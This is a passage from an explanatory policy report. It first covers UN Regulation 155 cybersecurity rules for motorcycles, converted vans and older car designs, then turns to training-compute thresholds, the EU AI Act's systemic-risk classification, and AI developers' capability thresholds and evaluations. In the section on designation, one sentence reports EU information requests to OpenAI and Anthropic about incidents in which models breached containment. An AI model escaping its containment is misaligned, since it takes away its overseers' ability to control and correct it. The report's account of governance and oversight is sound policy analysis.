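The Commission wanted to avoid putting motorcycles under both laws. It may exclude products from the Act only if the rules for their own sector protect them at least as well. The Commission concluded that Regulation 155 meets this condition and excluded category L in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (European Commission, 2025), now numbered 2025/1535. ACEM (2025), the European association of motorcycle makers, welcomed both acts.

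The exclusion has no transition period, so the Act will not apply to a moped of an existing type in 2028, but Regulation 155 will not be compulsory for it until June 2029. For the 18 months before then, a manufacturer could apparently sell a connected moped of an existing type without following either set of rules.

Some cycles with pedals and a motor belong to category L1e, the moped category, while ordinary e-bikes, whose motor only assists the rider, are outside EU vehicle approval law. The Commission found no technical difference between the two groups that is relevant to cybersecurity. On average, ordinary e-bikes make up 97% of what most bicycle manufacturers offer, and L1e cycles designed to pedal make up 3%. Requiring a vehicle-style management system for the 3% would have been a disproportionate burden, so the Commission left these cycles out of the Regulation 155 requirement and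 kept them under the Cyber Resilience Act with ordinary e-bikes.

Tractors, which are outside Regulation 155, will also come under the Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December 2027.

The British interim scheme for category L automatically follows EU requirements. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2025), the government expects to include Regulation 155 in a permanent scheme after a public consultation. EU rules for category L apply directly in Northern Ireland.

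Suppliers have begun to sell parts for the new requirement. ETN's *Moottoripyörien kyberturvasta tulee pakollista* (2026), a Finnish report, describes a range of Bosch controllers that separate a motorcycle's outside connections from its engine and brakes and pass on only permitted messages. The smallest version is designed to fit into existing electronics, which suggests that Bosch expects manufacturers to adapt some current models.

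### Softer rules for older designs

Regulation 155 has looser requirements for designs that an authority first approved before a cut-off date. The cut-off was 1 July 2024 for cars, goods vehicles and trailers, and is 1 July 2029 for category L.

A company that designed a car in 2017 could not have done so under a certified management system. If it demonstrates this, it may, like a moped maker, instead show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. Annex 5 lists measures against each kind of threat. If one is technically infeasible on an old design, the manufacturer may use another appropriate measure, but must give the authority its assessment of why the listed one would not work.

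The risk assessment must be just as thorough, although paragraph 5.1.1 allows the manufacturer of the 2017 car to do it retrospectively. The manufacturer must also test its protections and make sure that the car can detect attacks and keep data for investigating them. If the car has little spare computing capacity, the detection and data requirements may be harder to meet than the risk assessment.

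The leniency also covers "each extension" of an early approval and has no end date. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Regulation's first amendment, in November 2022, clarified how the leniency applies when the manufacturer requests the extension after the cut-off. A car approved in June 2024 could therefore receive a new entertainment system in 2031 and still qualify. A complete redesign of its electronics would probably end the leniency, because it would create a new vehicle type that needs a new approval.

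To get the lenient treatment, a manufacturer needed approval for its cars before the cut-off, which came six days before the EU stopped registering new cars that did not comply. British law took effect after the cut-off, so a company that sells only in Britain and first applies in 2026 must meet the full requirements, however old its design is.

### Models that manufacturers withdrew

Some manufacturers stopped selling older models in the EU instead of re-engineering them. Volkswagen dropped the up!, a small car launched in 2011, ahead of the July 2024 deadline. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said that keeping it would have required a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive.

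Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in spring 2024 and most versions of its petrol 718 sports cars soon afterwards, citing the cybersecurity rules. It continued to sell both models in other markets, and it kept the rarest versions of the 718 on sale in the EU for longer under the rules for small series.

Both companies could have sought approval under the lenient rules for older designs, so those rules evidently did not make adaptation cheap enough. But the cars were near the end of their production runs, and Porsche had an electric Macan ready to replace the petrol one. The Regulation may have led the companies to drop the cars a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. Manufacturers also have an interest in blaming regulators when they drop a popular car.

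A withdrawal does not protect existing owners. Regulation 155 does not require a manufacturer to monitor attacks on cars it sold if it never obtained approval for their type.

### Changes and conversions

After approval, a manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents it submitted. The authority either accepts that the existing approval still covers the vehicle or assesses the vehicle further and may require a new test report. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to need a filing with FDA.

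The approval also depends on the company's management certificate. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, this counts as a modification of the approval under paragraph 6.11, and the authority may withdraw the approval as well. A manufacturer therefore has to maintain its security work after passing the assessment.

Van makers often sell an unfinished vehicle that a second company turns into an ambulance or a motorhome. The second company may know little about the vehicle's electronics. IO+'s *These days, even RVs need to protect themselves against hackers* (2026) points out that this arrangement makes it unclear which manufacturer is responsible for which software. One German motorhome maker, Ahorn Camp, says its new models on a Renault base comply with Regulation 155.

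UN experts discussed the problem at two workshops in early 2026. A draft listed on GlobalAutoRegs covered any vehicle type based on another, including models that two manufacturers develop or sell together. France asked for clear criteria so that a converter could tell whether its vehicle needed a more detailed review.

Under the resulting guidance, as submitted in July, a conversion needs a new approval unless the converter provides clear evidence that the original approval is still valid. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance covers how to recognise a conversion that matters for cybersecurity, how the conversion affects the original electronics, what risks its connections create, and whether it affects the management system. GRVA amended this text before adopting it, and its parent body is due to consider it together with draft Supplement 4.

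A company that fits wheelchair lifts to minibuses should find it fairly easy to justify a lift that only draws power from the battery. If the lift also reads the minibus's internal network to check that the vehicle is stationary, the company would have to explain what else could travel over that link. It may need information from the original manufacturer to do so, and a small company has little power to demand it.

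In the British consultation, 17 respondents agreed that approval should be compulsory where a later stage of manufacture may affect the base vehicle's cybersecurity, and two disagreed. The government gave later-stage manufacturers an extra year, until June 2028.

### Vehicles already on the road

The EU and British rules control the approval of new vehicle types and the registration of new vehicles. They do not require anyone to analyse the threats to a car that was already registered when the rules took effect, even if it has a mobile data connection and will be in use for another 15 years.

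The manufacturer must keep monitoring an approved type until no vehicle of that type remains in use. For two similar cars, one from 2023 and one from 2025, only the newer car's manufacturer might therefore have to watch for attacks.

Several kinds of new vehicle also remain outside the compulsory rules:

- trailers, in both the EU and Great Britain;
- British small-series cars, kit cars and single imports;
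- mopeds and motorcycles of existing types, until June 2029 in the EU;
- British special purpose vehicles, until July 2029.

The British government has said it may reconsider trailers if evidence shows a greater risk or if the EU makes approval compulsory for them. A trailer manufacturer can apply voluntarily in the meantime, and every country that applies the Regulation would have to accept the result.

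## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Most laws on advanced AI models apply above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Legislators usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while American laws and bills mostly use 10^26. Regulators can't determine training compute by inspecting the finished model, as they can check a trailer for a control unit, so they have to rely on the developer's records or an estimate.

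### Estimating the operations

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets). The forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

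In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is wrong and far above the threshold.

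A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

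Providers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10^25.

### What the EU total includes

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data.

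The rule also covers synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. If a provider generates 100 samples, keeps the best ten and does not publish the data, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find those ten. If it builds a model by merging the weights of existing models, it must add the compute used to train those models.

The European Commission lets providers leave out:

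- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and tests that only diagnose the model;
- experiments that improve the model only through what the researchers learned from them;
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.

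The distillation entry can make a large difference. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent model far above the threshold.

### From 10^23 to 10^25

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, but the definition sets no compute threshold. Under the threshold the Commission added, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this threshold, providers count only the compute that directly updated the parameters.

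The Commission based the figure on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took the least compute. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication, and a model's actual abilities can override it. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be one if it is unusually capable.

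The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic-risk. Open-source developers whose models cross the threshold also lose their exemption from some of the documentation duties.

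A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The notice must give the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

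A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because any later training it does on the model adds to the total. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 and the two-week notification period starts, unless it already started when the company planned the extra training. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a provider that fails to notify it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

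### Models that another company modifies

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself.

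The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because the compute needed to train on a given amount of extra data grows with the size of the model. A fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. For Llama 3.1, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most companies would use to adapt a model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

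If a company modifying a model does not know how much compute the original took to train and cannot estimate it, its limit is a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. This limit can be lower than the one for a company that knows the figure. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, six times as much as one that does not.

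### The state laws

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law uses the higher threshold.

California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in a different number format. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law covers a developer once it begins training a model above the threshold. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents to the state.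 Heavier duties, such as the risk framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

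The amendment removed most of the difference between the two states' coverage tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the recent state laws as sharing the 10^26-operation definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states that have enacted such a law. A Utah bill proposed a similar test, pairing 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

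### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a threshold, but several bills contain one. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from mid-2026, uses the same 10^26 operations. FPF points out that, unlike the state laws, it would also require a minimum revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could then train a model of any size without having any obligations under the act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole".

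The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, closes the loophole for the basic duties and adds a spending test for the heavier ones. All three of its tiers start from 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Gross revenue, previous 36 months | AI development spending, same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reporting |
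| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published risk framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no risk framework. The spending test prevents the heavier duties from falling on a company with large revenue but a modest AI programme. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

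The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts compute much as SB 53 does. It does not mention synthetic data, which the EU guidelines count, so the same model could have a higher total under the guidelines than under the bill. The bill also has no equivalent of the one-third rule. If a small company fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the result seems to meet the definition of a frontier model, which adds compute from later changes to compute from the original training. But the definition of a frontier developer reads more naturally as requiring the company to have used that much compute itself.

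An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation and would have to review them at least every two years. The bill does not let the official lower them. Yet the official would have to set them at the level best suited to cover models that present catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. If cheaper training made a dangerous model possible at 5 × 10^25 operations, the official would have a reason to lower the threshold and no power to do it. (The clause also refers to a "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which have numbers rather than letters. It presumably means paragraph 12.)

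An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made the definition harder to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead define a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

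Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had introduced the July text. Broadband Breakfast still gave the threshold as 10^26 after the revision. Two more bills followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

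Errors in a threshold would matter more under these two bills than under SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer just above the threshold to write reports, whereas the MONITOR Act would bar it from releasing its model without approval. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit the inputs to frontier development. Training compute is an obvious input to limit, so the law could restrict compute as well as use it to determine which companies are covered.

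### How well compute tracks capability

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because the number combines a model's size with the amount of training data and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) because it is measurable, developers can know it before training ends, and outsiders can check it to some extent. They recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as the final measure of risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

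The two models in the worked examples support Hooker's point. Llama 3.1 took about eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most of the benchmarks it used. The EU presumption covers only the weaker model. However, Meta had planned its training run, so it could have told a regulator in advance that Llama would cross 10^25. Before training, no benchmark could have shown how DeepSeek-V3 would perform. This is a good reason to use compute early, but not to ignore benchmark results once they exist.

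#### Better algorithms

A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace had continued, a developer could by now match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Models below a fixed threshold can therefore become more and more capable.

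Whether a compute threshold should fall as algorithms improve depends on the law's purpose. FRONTIER and SB 53 define catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, so better algorithms are a reason to lower their thresholds. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this level will rise over time. A developer that matched the best model of 2023 today would be far behind, so better algorithms do not by themselves require a lower threshold in the EU. Regulators can adjust either kind of threshold, but the same adjustment would not suit both purposes.

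#### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the smaller model benefits from its parent's training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a set of small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its reasoning model R1. The version with 14 billion parameters outperformed an open reasoning model more than twice its size. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the parent usually needed a large training run, so a regulator would already know about it. That helps much less when a company other than the parent's developer does the distillation through a paid service, because the parent's risk assessment may not cover the resulting model.

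Reinforcement learning is easier to account for, because it uses compute that a developer can count. SB 53 and FRONTIER include it by name, and under the EU's general rule a provider should include it too. But it changes how a model's capability relates to its total training compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally less capable model, because the company had put more effort into training after the initial run. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to predict, because a developer plans its main run months ahead but may decide on further rounds only after seeing how the model performs. This is presumably why the European Commission tells providers to keep monitoring their compute use.

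#### Compute at the time of use

Training-compute totals exclude the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models often do better when they work on a problem for longer or try it several times. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its abstract puzzles. With the same training compute, the model scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute to answer.

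The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid increase in inference compute, which is used to run a model after training, could derail governance based on training thresholds. Defenders can reply that a developer can still state the training total before release, but this reply is weak because the developer can't know how much compute its customers will later spend on a hard problem. The best argument for the threshold is that a model usually needs substantial training before extra inference compute helps much.

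### How many models are above each threshold

When EU legislators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, GPT-4 was probably the only released model above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Its count relies partly on estimates, because many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data. The number has continued to rise, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

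In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also estimated that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add only about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A rising number of models above the threshold isn't a problem if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone cause a disaster, since a second model with the same ability adds to the danger. It is harder to defend in the EU, where the class is meant for the most advanced models. If the class includes hundreds of models, many providers will have to argue that theirs is an exception, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will have to read their arguments.

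### Where the EU review stands

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, although most amendments to the AI Act have to go through the legislative procedure, according to its answers to common questions. It would adopt a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

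According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold by April 2026, but it had not committed to doing so. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold. Providers must therefore still notify the Commission about any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, including models well behind the current leaders.

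The Commission has some reason to hesitate over changing the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American figure and reduce the number of notifications, but the presumption would no longer cover a model like Llama 3.1, or a model that was more capable at the same compute. A relative threshold would fit the Act's definition better, but it would lose the predictability that makes compute useful. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP can now compare it with a fixed number. Under a relative threshold, it would also need to know the size of its largest competitor's latest run, which the competitor may never publish.

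## Capability tests and designation for AI models

The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a proxy for a model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it at least matches the most advanced models when evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

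As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have specified those tools and benchmarks. As groundwork, its Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and the six reports listed by JRC (2025) include a framework for categorising general-purpose models. Without official benchmarks, the Commission recognises only two events that oblige a provider to notify it: training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider.

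Under the wording of Article 51, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP enters the systemic-risk class as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider then owes the extra duties. But the European Commission tells providers below the compute threshold that it does not expect them to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. A provider that relied on this guidance would have a good argument against a fine, so in practice the duties depend on compute until the Commission designates the model.

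### Arguing that a model does not belong

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission assesses whether the arguments manifestly call into question the presumption of systemic risk.

The most obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants benchmark results as evidence, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. Because notification can be due before training starts, a provider may have only forecasts of these results, perhaps extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission may consider results that arrive later. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is easier to make for a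 model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 2 × 10^26.

Suppose a company trained a model in late 2026 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1, and the model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 did in 2024. The training compute would count against the company, but it could show, as it needs to, that the model's benchmark scores were far behind those of the leading models.

A provider can also argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. It can't rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. The Commission instead counts safeguards towards the duties that follow from classification. This is sensible, since someone who steals or downloads a model may be able to remove its safeguards, but it is hard to see what argument remains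 for a highly capable general-purpose model.

Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

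The rules are less clear about a model that was among the leaders when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets providers request reassessment only for models that the Commission designated using the criteria below. The Commission says its decision on a provider's arguments against classification may set conditions for a future reassessment, but a provider that never contested the classification has no obvious procedure for leaving the class.

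### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, lists what the Commission must take into account when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
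- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria. Parameters, data and compute describe how a developer built the model, and user counts describe how widely it is used. Only the entry on benchmarks and evaluations deals mainly with what the model can do. The European Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which matters for AI agents because their abilities depend heavily on both.

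Because the test is "capabilities or an impact", the Commission could in principle designate a moderately capable model that thousands of companies had built into their software. The 10,000-user presumption would establish only the model's reach, and the Commission would still have to find its impact equivalent. The user counts are a poor measure of use for models with downloadable weights, because people can run those without registering.

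The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The alert is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. After at least six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

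The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition.

### No announced designation or rebuttal

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, but it does not seem to have done so. Some websites report designations in May 2026, but these reports cite no official source and are not reliable.

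The alert route has had little time to operate, because the Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel as still scoping its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment.

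The systemic-risk class is not empty, because models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP enter it without a designation. The AI Office sent providers its first formal information requests in late August 2026, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

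### The companies' own thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks focus more directly on what a model can do. They describe dangerous capabilities and commit the company to particular safeguards once a model has them. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | One capability threshold | What reaching it requires | What prompts a fresh evaluation |
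|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 and February 2026 | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against that misuse and stronger protection of the model's weights | In 2025, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements; from February 2026, risk reports every three to six months and the release of a significantly more capable model |
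| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High" cyber capability, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | A new frontier model, a large step in what agents can do, or a change such as releasing the weights |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A review before external release showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and security for the weights | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

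OpenAI's threshold describes a skill, which testers can look for by letting a model attack a well-defended practice network. Google DeepMind's threshold includes the resulting harm, so testers also need a threat model that estimates who would use the model's help and how much damage they would do with it.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose Anthropic had last fully tested a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and then trained another with 4 × 10^25 FLOP using algorithms twice as efficient. Training compute would only have doubled, but effective compute would have risen fourfold, enough to prompt a full assessment under the 2025 policy. Anthropic used calendar time to account for improvements made after training because it had no good way to measure their effect.

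The other two companies also began with numerical triggers for evaluation. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind, in its May 2024 framework, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The difference suggests that nobody knew the right interval. A numerical trigger can at least apply during training, whereas one based on release could miss a model that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's framework partly covers that gap by including significant agents that it deploys only within the company.

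### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

Capability triggers have a circularity problem. If a law required safety evaluations only for models that can help someone build a biological weapon, a developer that had never evaluated its models for this ability could truthfully say it knew of none that qualified.

The usual approach is to apply a simple first filter that picks out more models than necessary, then evaluate those models. The EU uses compute as the filter, and its rebuttal procedure lets some models leave the systemic-risk class. For models in that class, the voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, adds another stage. Signatories run lighter tests at set points during development, defined by measures such as time or compute, and a full assessment before release.

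The companies also assess models in stages. OpenAI uses automated tests to decide where it needs deeper studies. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds to leave time to prepare safeguards. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a strong model that fell below the EU threshold. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which was well below the threshold, and the additional training was small by comparison. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models on sale.

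Even if the EU's duties had applied at the time, DeepSeek would not have had to notify the Commission or test R1 for systemic risks. The Commission could have designated the model based on its published benchmark results, but DeepSeek released the weights at the same time as those results, so anyone could have downloaded them before the designation. The Act's drafters anticipated part of this problem in Recital 111, which notes that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

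OpenAI could monitor o1's users and cut them off, but DeepSeek had no such control over downloaded copies of R1. This weakens an argument that a defender of the filter could make, that R1 added little danger because o1 was already available and about as good.

As a second filter, the Commission could use its power to add benchmarks and ask providers of all general-purpose models, including those far below 10^25 FLOP, to report results on a standard set. This should take little extra work, since most developers already publish such scores. The AI Office could use the results to identify models that deserve a closer look before or soon after release, although a high mathematics score does not show that a model can help with weapons.

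Even that would miss abilities that appear later. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues studied ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. They estimated that most of these improved performance on relevant tasks as much as using five times the training compute would, usually at a tiny fraction of the training cost. On that estimate, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

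### How reliably tests place a model

A filter followed by evaluation works only if the evaluation can show which side of a threshold a model is on. The companies have had trouble with this. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the model could have multiplied scores by as little as 1.3 or as much as 6.3.

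Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. OpenAI reasoned the same way in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but it means that developers often treat a model as having reached a threshold when it is not clearly below it.

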